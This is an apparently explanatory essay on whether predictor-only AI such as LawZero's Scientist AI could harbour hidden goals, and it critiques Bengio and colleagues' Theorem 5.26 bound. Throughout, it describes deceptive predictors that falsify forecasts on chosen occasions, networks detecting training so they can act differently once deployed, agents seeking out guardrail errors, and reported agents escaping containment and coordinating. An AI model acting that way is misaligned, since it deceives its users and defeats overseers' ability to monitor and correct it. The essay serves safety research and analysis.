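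Prediction leaves much less room for this shortcut, because almost all of the complexity is in the world model, which honest and deceptive networks both need. Once a network has that model, the instruction to give the probabilities with the lowest expected loss adds very little to its description.

A network whose goal is prediction also needs a rule for what it is predicting, such as "whatever appears on these websites from 2015 to 2022". Hubinger and colleagues call this rule the network's "camera". The rule has to cover unfamiliar cases, such as a future in which no humans collect data. The shortest rule may be to infer whatever process is most likely to be supplying the data, but this brings back the problem of an oracle that predicts as if it were in a simulation. A rule that allows only physical sources avoids the problem but is longer. A deceptive network could work out the rule when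 it needs to, but it would still need a way to measure progress towards its own goal.

Invented figures show how close this comparison could be. Suppose each extra bit of description halves a network's chance of emerging from training. Suppose also that an honest predictor needs 10 bits for its goal and 30 for its data rule, while a deceptive network needs 20 bits for its goal and 15 for measuring it. The deceptive network's description is 5 bits shorter, so that network is 32 times as likely to emerge. If simpler data collection cuts the honest network's data rule to 20 bits, the honest network becomes 32 times as likely as the deceptive one. Hubinger and colleagues recommend keeping data collection simple for this reason. Nobody knows the real figures, and real training doesn't follow description length this neatly.

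The claim that prediction is the easiest objective therefore holds only if the goal and its data rule together are about as short as the simplest dangerous alternative. Scientist AI may lose some of this advantage because its target also depends on the difference between a fact and a report, and between observing an answer and intervening to release it.

Hubinger and colleagues give two more reasons for optimism. Training a network to predict the next word doesn't directly reward long-range aims, and the network gains little at first from information about its own situation. Neither advantage is permanent, because information about how AI companies work eventually helps to predict what they write, and predicting people requires mechanisms for long-range planning.

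A predictor's indifference could also be dangerous. To answer a hard question, a very capable network might search internally through possible algorithms and run the one that works best. If that algorithm turned out to be a harmful agent, a pure predictor, unlike a system with good aims, would have no reason not to run it.

### Whether training would wear away a hidden goal

Even if a deceptive predictor emerged, it might not survive further training. Cohen and Hutter divide such a predictor into a part that makes an honest forecast and a part that decides whether to release it. During training, the deciding part must always choose release. A constant instruction to release would work equally well, and the deciding part's weights could then do something more useful, such as improving the forecasts. Cohen and Hutter conclude that training would probably replace the deciding part. Its choices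 can't prevent this, because only one choice is acceptable and each update changes many weights at once.

A common training penalty is one way this could happen. Suppose the penalty shrinks every weight by 0.01% per step unless the loss gradient counteracts the shrinkage. After 100,000 steps, a weight that doesn't affect any training answer will be about 22,000 times smaller. If the network's ability to recognise a flood day and lie about it depends on such weights, that ability disappears.

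The argument is weaker if the same weights also help with forecasting. A network that uses one planning mechanism both to predict engineers and to pursue its own goal would predict engineers less well if it lost that mechanism. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that shared weights complicate their argument, and say they are less confident in arguments that depend on a network's architecture. They compare the case to a network that learns to identify the subjects of pictures and the artists on audio recordings. If developers stop training it on audio, its ability to recognise artists fades as its weights adapt to pictures.

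The premise is that an ability with no use in training will fade before it can do harm. The comparison makes this plausible but doesn't show how quickly the ability would fade, so developers could stop training while some of it remains.

Cohen and Hutter also question how the deciding part would come to have a long-range objective. That part exists only because it once helped with forecasts, and forecasting doesn't require it to represent a world that continues after the next update. It doesn't need to identify itself with a particular computer either, since existing planning algorithms work without that belief. These points are a good reason to doubt that deceptive predictors arise easily, but they don't rule out a network reusing the long-range objectives it has learned to model in people.

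### Goals copied from human text

A predictor with no hidden objective of its own can still produce goal-directed behaviour when someone samples text from it and acts on the result. People write to persuade, entertain and coordinate, and Fornasiere and colleagues note that a network trained directly on their text learns how they pursue these goals through language.

Cohen and Hutter argue that imitation of this kind is unlikely to cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they did. A network that did these things would be such a poor imitation of a person that good training should prevent it.

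This argument is persuasive for situations like those in the training data. But the data contain no examples of people who suddenly become able to take control of the world, so predicting what such people would do requires extrapolation. The argument is also stronger for an imitator than for a predictor. An imitator would have to do many strikingly inhuman things to take over the world, whereas a predictor could cause a disaster by returning 0.1 instead of 0.9 on one flood day.

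Cohen and Hutter also reject an argument from David Krueger (2019) that a network might learn to imitate people as if they planned perfectly, because "achieve this goal as well as possible" is often a shorter description than "achieve it as a person would". They answer that such a network would fit the whole dataset badly, because even people who spend hours on the wording of a paper don't first seize the world's resources to make sure they finish it. A rule that switched to perfect planning only in special cases would be longer than one that always imitates people.

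Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that a network able to simulate human planning must itself be able to plan. Cohen and Hutter reply that a simulated plan has no effect until something carries it out. If a network works out which emails a person would send to have computers manufactured, the result is numbers in memory, and nobody has sent the emails. This reply fails if a developer connects the network's outputs to an email account.

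In a 2022 story by Gwern Branwen, a network comes to treat its own recent actions as part of the origin story of a superintelligent AI, and continues that story. Cohen and Hutter think this is unlikely unless someone sets it up deliberately. They add that a human author can describe a character taking over the world but can't write a plan that would work. This limits what the character could achieve, but a network could still imitate any bad behaviour that human authors can describe.

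### What happens when the text about AI changes

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training text about AI affects how a model behaves in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied how much of the training text discussed well-behaved or badly behaved AI. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI notably increased misaligned behaviour, while adding documents about aligned AI reduced the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Post-training, the further training that developers use to turn a text predictor into an assistant, weakened these effects but did not eliminate them.

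Tice and colleagues describe their study as the first controlled study of whether text about AI makes language models behave the way the text describes. It is good evidence that goals and habits can come from text, because the researchers changed the text themselves instead of comparing models that differed in many other ways. The experiment doesn't show that any model had an inner optimiser or concealed its aims during training.

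Accurate prediction alone could produce an effect like this. Suppose a predictor has read 100 stories in which an AI system faces a certain dilemma, and the system behaves badly in 45 of them. The correct probability that the system behaves badly in the next such story is 0.45. If people add 400 stories in which the system behaves well, the correct probability falls to 0.09. The predictor is equally accurate about the stories it has read in both cases. But if a developer lets sampled endings control a real system, that system will behave badly five times as often without the added stories.

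These results are about how models behave, and don't show whether text about AI would also distort a predictor's estimate of, say, the chance that a dam will fail. Contextualised data should help prevent such distortion. The risk is greater if someone asks the predictor how an AI system like itself would answer, because text about AI would then be evidence about the answer.

Evidence from commercial assistants is harder to apply to pure predictors. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues note that all current cutting-edge language models have also gone through reinforcement learning. If one of these assistants deceives someone in a test, the behaviour could come from the text it learned to predict or from the rewards it received later. To tell which, researchers need to test the same model before and after reinforcement learning.

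### Taking away memory

A developer can try to make a dangerous objective less useful by running every query on the same frozen weights and keeping nothing from one query to the next. The 2019 paper gives reasons to expect this to help. Memory lets a network store intermediate results and carry out longer computations, which makes complex search easier to learn. If the memory also lasts across training episodes, the network could learn what training selects for before training corrects the network's own objective.

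A network with no memory between queries can't count how many questions it has answered or tell whether it has already lied. A plan that depends on such information has to fit within a single query. But the deceptive network at the dam needs no memory, because the question includes the news of the flood and the rule for answering it is in the weights. Separate copies of the network can also behave consistently without communicating, because every query runs on the same weights.

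The surrounding software may also restore memory. The network can continue a plan from one query to the next if a program includes earlier answers in each new question, or if the network has access to a shared file or a saved conversation. Developers therefore have to check the whole system for memory, including everything a user connects to the predictor.

### Taking away rewards for outcomes

The ban on deriving training signals from the consequences of released answers removes a training setup that encourages a long-range objective. The 2019 paper describes such a setup as the most plausible source of one.

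Byrnes suggests two ways to make the separation stricter. Developers can train only on questions whose answers already exist, such as the next word of an old text. They can also update the weights by backpropagation, which calculates from the intended program how each weight affects the loss, rather than by trying random changes and keeping those that improve the measured score.

Suppose a network's computation happens to disturb the computer's memory and falsely lower its own recorded loss. Training by trial and error would keep this behavior because the recorded loss fell. Backpropagation differentiates the program as written, which doesn't include hardware faults, so the gradients don't account for this reduction. Byrnes expects training with backpropagation to be as likely to drop the behavior as to keep it.

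Developers can also reward a network for outcomes by accident. In another of Byrnes's examples, a network learns from a continuous stream of share prices while people secretly read its predictions. They buy whenever it predicts a rise, which pushes the price up, but do nothing when it predicts a fall. Its predictions of rises tend to come true and its predictions of falls often don't, so it gradually stops predicting falls. The developers have unintentionally rewarded it for moving the market. Byrnes suggests giving the network information about when people have acted on its predictions, so that it can learn the real cause of the rise.

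Even without these signals, a network could acquire an objective because the objective is compact, or because the network reuses machinery for modelling people. It could also learn to imitate goals in text, which needs no reward for outcomes. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that Scientist AI starts training without goals, because its weights are random, and that the posterior it is trained towards has no goals either. They recognise that it could still acquire goals during training.

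As a further check, they pair the predictor with a generator that proposes explicit causal explanations for people to inspect, which they expect to make preferences harder to hide. This should expose a preference that requires an implausible explanation, but it may miss one that fits a plausible explanation, because the predictor also judges how credible each explanation is.

Later training can undo the protection. If a company rewards a finished predictor for answers that customers like, the training signal again depends on outcomes. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger and colleagues consider two possible results. The network might remain a predictor and simply predict a particular kind of helpful author, or it might keep only the planning machinery it had used to model that author and use it to pursue reward directly. They consider the first result plausible but uncertain, and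 suggest mixing ordinary prediction back into the later training so that the network can't discard its general model of the world. They also say it is very hard to tell from the outside which result a developer has.

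## The 2026 argument that dangerous predictors are rare

In their 2026 safety paper, Bengio and colleagues try to show that training rarely produces networks with hidden goals. This would help if nobody can tell from the outside whether a finished network has one. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, describes the chance of training a dangerous predictor as "extremely small" under clearly stated conditions. Bengio and colleagues prove that this chance is at most the product of two quantities and give informal reasons to expect the product to be small, but they don't put a number on the chance.

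### What counts as dangerous

The designers first choose a harmful event, H. In one of the paper's examples, H is that the system has reduced people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down. Before the system releases an answer, the guardrail uses the predictor to estimate the probability of H if the system releases the answer and if it doesn't. It converts both probabilities to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by at least a threshold α.

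Suppose releasing an answer would raise the probability of H from 0.010 to 0.012. The log-odds rise from −4.60 to −4.41, an increase of 0.18. A guardrail with α = 0.1 withholds the answer, but one with α = 0.5 releases it. When risks are low, log-odds measure relative changes, so going from one in a million to two in a million raises the log-odds about as much as going from 0.010 to 0.020.

Another threshold, A_safe, applies to everything the system releases over its period of use. A predictor is dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than A_safe, compared with a system that never answers. If A_safe is 0.7, for example, a predictor is dangerous if it would multiply the odds of H by more than about 2.

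The guardrail releases answers based on the predictor's own estimates, but the definition uses the exact Bayesian posterior to measure how much those answers raise the risk. A predictor that underestimates the harm from its answers can therefore pass its own guardrail and still count as dangerous. The definition doesn't require goals, so a network that causes H through a simple misunderstanding also counts as dangerous.

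### Safety in the limit

An appendix to the paper contains a simpler result, the most defensible version of the claim that accuracy is enough. If the network's answers approach the posterior as training continues, its guardrail comes to make the same decisions as an ideal guardrail that uses the exact posterior. So if the ideal guardrail keeps the total increase in the log-odds of H within A_safe, the network's guardrail will too in the limit.

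This argument holds even if hidden goals are common. A network might contain an inner optimiser, but if every answer matches the posterior, the optimiser can't use those answers to pursue a goal.

The argument needs a small safety margin. If the increase in log-odds under the posterior is exactly α, the ideal guardrail withholds the answer, but a network whose estimate is slightly lower releases it. This could happen however closely the network approximates the posterior. Making the network's threshold slightly stricter solves the problem.

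The assumption that the ideal guardrail is adequate is harder to justify. Bengio and colleagues say that its adequacy doesn't follow from the rule for single answers and that designers have to check or assume it for each use. The check relies on the same posterior as the guardrail. If that posterior underestimates a hazard, as it did at the dam under the altered prior, the guardrail can release harmful answers without the check detecting a problem.

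Bengio and colleagues expect the posterior to be cautious even if it gives a lot of weight to a hypothesis about a malicious agent. A hypothesis that correctly describes such an agent would predict the harm the agent causes, so the guardrail would withhold more answers. This reasoning doesn't apply to a hypothesis such as *defector*, which understates the harm.

The limit result also doesn't apply to any particular network, because every real training run stops before the limit. A network could become dangerous before then, and developers might stop training at that point. The paper's main theorem addresses this possibility.

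### A bound for every stage of training

Training is partly random. Developers start with random weights, for example, so repeated runs produce different networks. Bengio and colleagues want to limit the probability that a run has produced a dangerous predictor by any given training step.

They group predictors into loss bands. A loss band contains all the predictors whose training loss, which measures their distance from the posterior, lies within the same narrow range, such as 0.110 to 0.111. The bound is the product of two quantities:

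- R_shell describes random networks before any training. Some fraction of the random networks in each loss band is dangerous, and R_shell is the largest of these fractions.
- C_bad describes the effect of training. It is an upper limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous fraction in any band, at any step.

Theorem 5.26 states that, at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

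To see why, suppose there are three loss bands and C_bad is 1,000.

| Loss band | Training runs now in this band | Dangerous fraction of random networks | Highest possible dangerous fraction after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10% | 1 in 10 million | 0.0001 |
| Middle | 30% | 1 in 1 million | 0.001 |
| Low | 60% | 1 in 5 million | 0.0002 |

Weighting the last column by the share of runs in each band gives a probability of at most 0.00043. The theorem uses the largest entry in that column for every band, so its bound is 0.001, the product of C_bad (1,000) and R_shell (10⁻⁶). If C_bad were a million, the bound would be 1, which is true of any probability.

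The proof is just this weighted average, and Bengio and colleagues describe the theorem as algebraic once its main requirement holds. The requirement is that a finite C_bad exists and that training never produces a kind of network that had zero probability at the start. With a limited number of bands and training steps, the second condition guarantees a finite C_bad, because a fraction that starts at one in a million can grow by at most a factor of a million. The theorem is therefore informative only if someone can show that C_bad is much smaller than this limit.

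LawZero also says that accuracy and safety reinforce each other. Theorem 5.26 doesn't establish this, because its bound is the same for every loss band, so it doesn't fall as the predictor becomes more accurate. Any support for the claim has to come from the limit result or from the more detailed argument about why dangerous predictors are rare.

### Why both factors might be small

The argument for a small R_shell concerns harms that require many wrong safety judgments. To escape human oversight, for instance, a system might have to get a long series of actions past the guardrail. A predictor would have to underestimate the harm of each one while staying accurate enough elsewhere for people to keep using it. Bengio and colleagues compare such a predictor to a needle in a haystack, because many predictors have the same total error but very few have their errors on the particular actions the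 harm requires.

C_bad should be small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal about the effects of released answers. Training does respond to other properties of a network, such as how well it fits the data and how steeply its loss changes. But it could favour dangerous networks only if they happened to have the properties it favours more often than other networks do.

Another appendix gives a geometric version of the rarity argument. It represents a predictor's errors as an arrow with one coordinate for each possible question. If the loss is the sum of the squared errors, arrows of the same length have the same loss, so the tips of the arrows in a very narrow loss band form the surface of a sphere. With many questions, nearly all of these arrows have their length spread across all the coordinates, so very few have unusually large errors on all the questions that matter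 for H.

In the simplest case, every direction is equally likely, and the paper gives a formula for how rare these arrows are. Suppose there are m critical questions, which are a tiny part of the total, and a predictor is dangerous only if its average squared error on them is at least c times its average on all questions. The formula then limits the dangerous fraction to about

e^(−m(c ln c − c + 1)/2).

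The table shows this limit for 10,000 critical questions. The last column gives the factor by which training would have to raise the probability of each critical error to cancel the limit, if the effects multiplied.

| Squared error on critical questions, relative to the average (c) | Largest dangerous fraction | Increase per error that cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.002 times |
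| 2 times | 10⁻⁸³⁹ | 1.21 times |
| 10 times | 10⁻³⁰⁴⁵⁷ | 1,110 times |

A tendency to make each critical error 21% more likely would be enough to undo the apparent safety of the middle row. Bengio and colleagues expect rarity to outweigh training's effect because there are vastly more possible questions than critical ones, and they expect the logarithm of training's effect to grow only with the number of critical questions. In this formula, however, the logarithm of the rarity also grows with the number of critical questions and does not depend on the total number of questions. Which effect is larger depends mainly on c.

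High accuracy on most questions helps because the errors that let harm through then have to be much larger than the network's usual errors, which makes c large. But the formula treats all directions as equally likely, and Bengio and colleagues warn that their estimate can fail if errors on critical questions hardly affect the loss. Many networks with the same loss could then have large errors on those questions.

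### One cause for ten thousand errors

The paper illustrates rarity with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. H is severe harm to many users who were healthy at first. Causing it would probably take many conversations in which the chatbot gradually makes people more vulnerable while the guardrail keeps judging its replies safe. Bengio and colleagues suppose that this requires 100 wrong judgments for each of 100 users, and that 1% of predictors in a loss band make any given one of these errors. If the errors are independent, the fraction of predictors that make all 10,000 is

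0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

They call this an illustration and say the theorem doesn't assume independence. R_shell is the actual fraction of predictors that make the whole pattern of errors, whatever causes those errors.

A neural network's errors are unlikely to be independent, because it uses the same weights to answer every question. Suppose one predictor in 10,000 has learned to label a conversation safe whenever the user thanks the chatbot. If vulnerable users usually thank it, this predictor could make all 10,000 errors. The fraction of predictors that are dangerous would then be at least 10⁻⁴, and the calculation that assumes independence would be too low by a factor of at least 10¹⁹⁹⁹⁶.

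Measuring how often predictors make each error wouldn't reveal the difference. The shared flaw would account for only one in 100 of the errors on any given question, so the error rate could still be 1%. The flaw might not raise the loss much either. If such conversations make up one in 100,000 training questions and each wrong answer adds 2 nats to the loss on that question, the average loss rises by 0.00002 nats.

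With R_shell at 10⁻⁴ and C_bad at 1,000, the theorem allows a 10% chance of a dangerous predictor. In an interview with the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Bengio says that even a 1% chance of something going very badly wrong is unacceptable to him. With the same R_shell, the bound is below 1% only if C_bad is below 100.

Untrained networks can also make coordinated errors. Developers can choose starting weights so that a network gives a probability close to 0.5 for every question. Bengio and colleagues suggest that this could favour safety, since a network might have to give harm a low probability to let it through. But their guardrail compares two probabilities. If both are about 0.5, the increase in log-odds is about zero, so the guardrail releases the answer.

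Suppose such a network publishes forecasts for 100 banks, each of which will almost certainly fail if its forecast is 0.5 or higher. Without a forecast, each bank fails with probability 0.02. H is the failure of at least 20 banks, which would be extremely unlikely if the network published nothing. If half the forecasts fall just above 0.5, about 50 banks fail. Most untrained networks could be dangerous in this example. R_shell would then be close to 1, because it is the largest dangerous fraction in any loss band, including those of untrained networks.

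The paper's appendix gives a separate bound for each loss band, which avoids combining the worst figures from different bands. To use these bounds, developers would need to show that dangerous predictors are rare in the low-loss bands where training ends.

### Random networks and trained ones

Random networks almost never reach those bands. If a network answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions at random, its chance of getting at least 900 right is less than 10⁻¹⁶¹. The fraction of networks in a band that are dangerous is still well defined, but nobody could measure it by generating random networks until enough of them were accurate.

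The case for a small R_shell is therefore a counting argument, which infers how likely something is from the share of possibilities that contain it. Other people have used counting arguments to reach the opposite conclusion about AI risk, that training is likely to produce deceptive networks. They reason that almost any long-range goal would give a network a reason to behave well during training, and very few of those goals are the intended one.

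A common objection is that the same method would show that machine learning can't work. Suppose there are 100 yes-or-no questions and a network learns the correct answers to 50 of them. There are 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, ways to answer the other 50, and only one is completely correct. If all were equally likely, a network would do no better than chance on new questions. Real networks often do much better because their training and structure favour some patterns over others.

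This objection weakens both the claim that deceptive networks are likely because there are many of them and the claim that dangerous predictors are unlikely because there are few. The example also shows that training can strongly favour a pattern without a direct signal for it. Nobody tells the network the answers to the other 50 questions, but it gets many of them right because the same weights produce all its answers. C_bad could therefore be large even if no signal rewards harm.

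Theorem 5.26 uses the distribution of networks that random starting weights produce, rather than assuming that all predictors are equally likely. This distribution may favour simple patterns. That would make a complicated plan for causing harm even rarer, but it could make a simple shared mistake, such as trusting every grateful user, more common.

Training might also favour dangerous networks because they are capable. The post *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* argues that the model that best predicts the data is likely to choose its outputs for their effects, because such consequentialist systems are more general than rules of thumb.

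Suppose one random predictor in 100,000 in some loss band is a general planner, and a tenth of these planners are dangerous. Dangerous planners then make up one in a million random predictors in that band. If training in that band produces planners half the time because general methods are easier to improve, 5% of trained predictors there are dangerous planners. This is a 50,000-fold increase, so C_bad is at least 50,000, even though training never favoured dangerous planners over safe ones.

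A commenter on the post objected that real predictors are models fitted to past observations, not advanced agents given the task of predicting. If so, planners may remain rare after training. The relevant quantity for Theorem 5.26 is how much more common planners become, which can't be determined from the lack of a reward for consequences alone.

### Small risks that add up

Even a guardrail with accurate estimates can allow serious harm if it evaluates each answer separately. Suppose it releases 1,000 answers, and each one raises the log-odds of H by 0.01. If these increases add up, they total 10 and multiply the odds of H by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. An initial probability of one in a million would rise to 2.2%, and one in 10,000 would rise to 69%.

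Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem. Their limit result requires the ideal guardrail to keep the total risk within A_safe, and they say that a real design must also establish how the risks of individual answers combine. A design could divide the permitted total equally among the answers. If A_safe is 0.1, which allows the odds to rise by about 10%, each of 1,000 answers could add 0.0001, and each of a million answers could add 0.0000001. A network would have to estimate each answer's effect extremely precisely to enforce such a limit.

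The combined risk of several answers can be smaller or larger than the sum of their individual risks. If a hundred people ask for the same public information, the last answer may add almost no risk beyond the first. Two answers may also be harmless alone but dangerous together, such as two halves of a recipe for a poison. The guardrail can account for both effects if it has a record of earlier answers, which the paper allows but doesn't require. If different people ask for the two halves, the record would need to cover all of them.

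The paper also mentions a running budget that shrinks as the system releases answers, but leaves the details to future work. A system in constant use would eventually exhaust this budget. The designers would then have to stop the system, raise A_safe or justify resetting the budget. Resetting it is reasonable if earlier answers can no longer contribute to H, but that is hard to know for a harm that builds up over years.

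### What the safety case leaves out

The theorem concerns danger that comes from the predictor itself. Bengio and colleagues exclude several other ways in which a system could cause harm:

- *Misuse.* A person could ask an honest predictor which of several attacks is most likely to succeed, and then carry it out.
- *Honest, uncoordinated mistakes.* A predictor may lack the data or computation to answer correctly. The argument about rarity also requires a harm that one ordinary mistake is unlikely to cause. At the dam, one wrong flood-day forecast could be enough. If 1% of random predictors in a loss band make that error, R_shell is at least 0.01.
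- *Adversarial questions.* Someone may write a question specifically to make the predictor fail.
- *Agents built on top of the predictor.* The surrounding code could choose actions by their predicted chance of achieving a goal, and the theorem doesn't show that the resulting agent is safe.
- *Several predictors that interact.* Each could pass its own test while their combined answers cause harm.

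The exclusion of agents matters because LawZero plans to build them. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio describes turning the predictor into an agent by asking how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. He expects similar mathematics to provide similar guarantees. He also warns that a capable agent could seek out its guardrail's errors, as the company's planning software did. He proposes that the predictor estimate how reliable each of its answers is and reject questions it can't answer reliably. This would help when the predictor rates its wrong answers as unreliable, but the predictor that trusts grateful users might rate them as reliable.

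### How to test the argument

Bengio and colleagues propose a test that could refute their claim: train many predictors from different random starting weights, group them by loss, and search each group for dangerous ones. If many predictors in a narrow loss band were dangerous, it would be hard to maintain that R_shell is tiny. The high rate could also mean that C_bad is large, but in either case the product of R_shell and C_bad would not be small.

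Failing to find a dangerous predictor would be much weaker evidence. If researchers tested 3,000 independent training runs and found none, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about one in 1,000. After 30 such runs, they could only be equally confident that it was below about 10%. Large models are too expensive to train thousands of times, and these figures also hold only if the researchers would recognise every dangerous predictor. Bengio and colleagues accept that such tests can refute the claim but can't confirm it on their own. They suggest using methods from statistical physics for estimating how common very rare states are.

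They also propose a test of C_bad. Researchers could take predictors with the same loss and check whether properties that training responds to, such as gradients, help identify the ones with a harmless stand-in for danger. If they do, training could favour dangerous predictors by favouring those properties. A negative result would be encouraging, though real danger might have different signs from the stand-in.

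There don't yet appear to be any published measurements of R_shell or C_bad. In a project listed on LawZero's research page, researchers studied a related question, whether a network can detect signs of training. They disrupted the internal activity of language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, either by masking parts of it or by adding random noise. The models could easily identify which sentence had been affected, often with perfect accuracy. They could also learn from examples to distinguish masking from noise. Because developers sometimes use masking during training, the researchers discuss whether a model could use it to recognize that it is being trained. That would make it easier for a deceptive network to behave differently once deployed, but the experiment didn't test whether any network does so.

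Recent incidents are also only indirect evidence. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, published in September 2026, discusses AI agents that escaped their containment and coordinated towards goals nobody had specified. These cases show that training can produce coordinated harmful behaviour without being designed to. But they involve agents, not predictors trained as LawZero proposes, so we can't use them to determine how large C_bad would be for Scientist AI.

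The closest published criticism is of an earlier result, the bound on harm in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* That bound requires the true theory to be among the predictor's hypotheses. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* argues that checking this for an open-ended system would mean checking that its model of the world is adequate, which is the safety problem the bound was meant to solve. Theorem 5.26 has a similar difficulty because its bound is small only if dangerous predictors are rare in every loss band after training. Anyone who could prove that the bound is small would already know that training rarely produces dangerous predictors.

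The theorem is still useful because it separates how common dangerous predictors are to begin with from how much training favours them, and researchers can investigate each question on its own. But without evidence on both, the theorem isn't a reason to rely on one predictor as the only safeguard.

*AI Safety* (2026), a September paper on combining safeguards, treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger system and recommends adding varied controls that are at least partly independent of it. The benefit depends on how independent the controls are. If a guardrail has a one in 10,000 chance of containing the flaw about grateful users, and a second guardrail independently has the same chance, the chance that both have it is one in 100 million. If they learned the flaw from the same data, that chance could still be close to one in 10,000.
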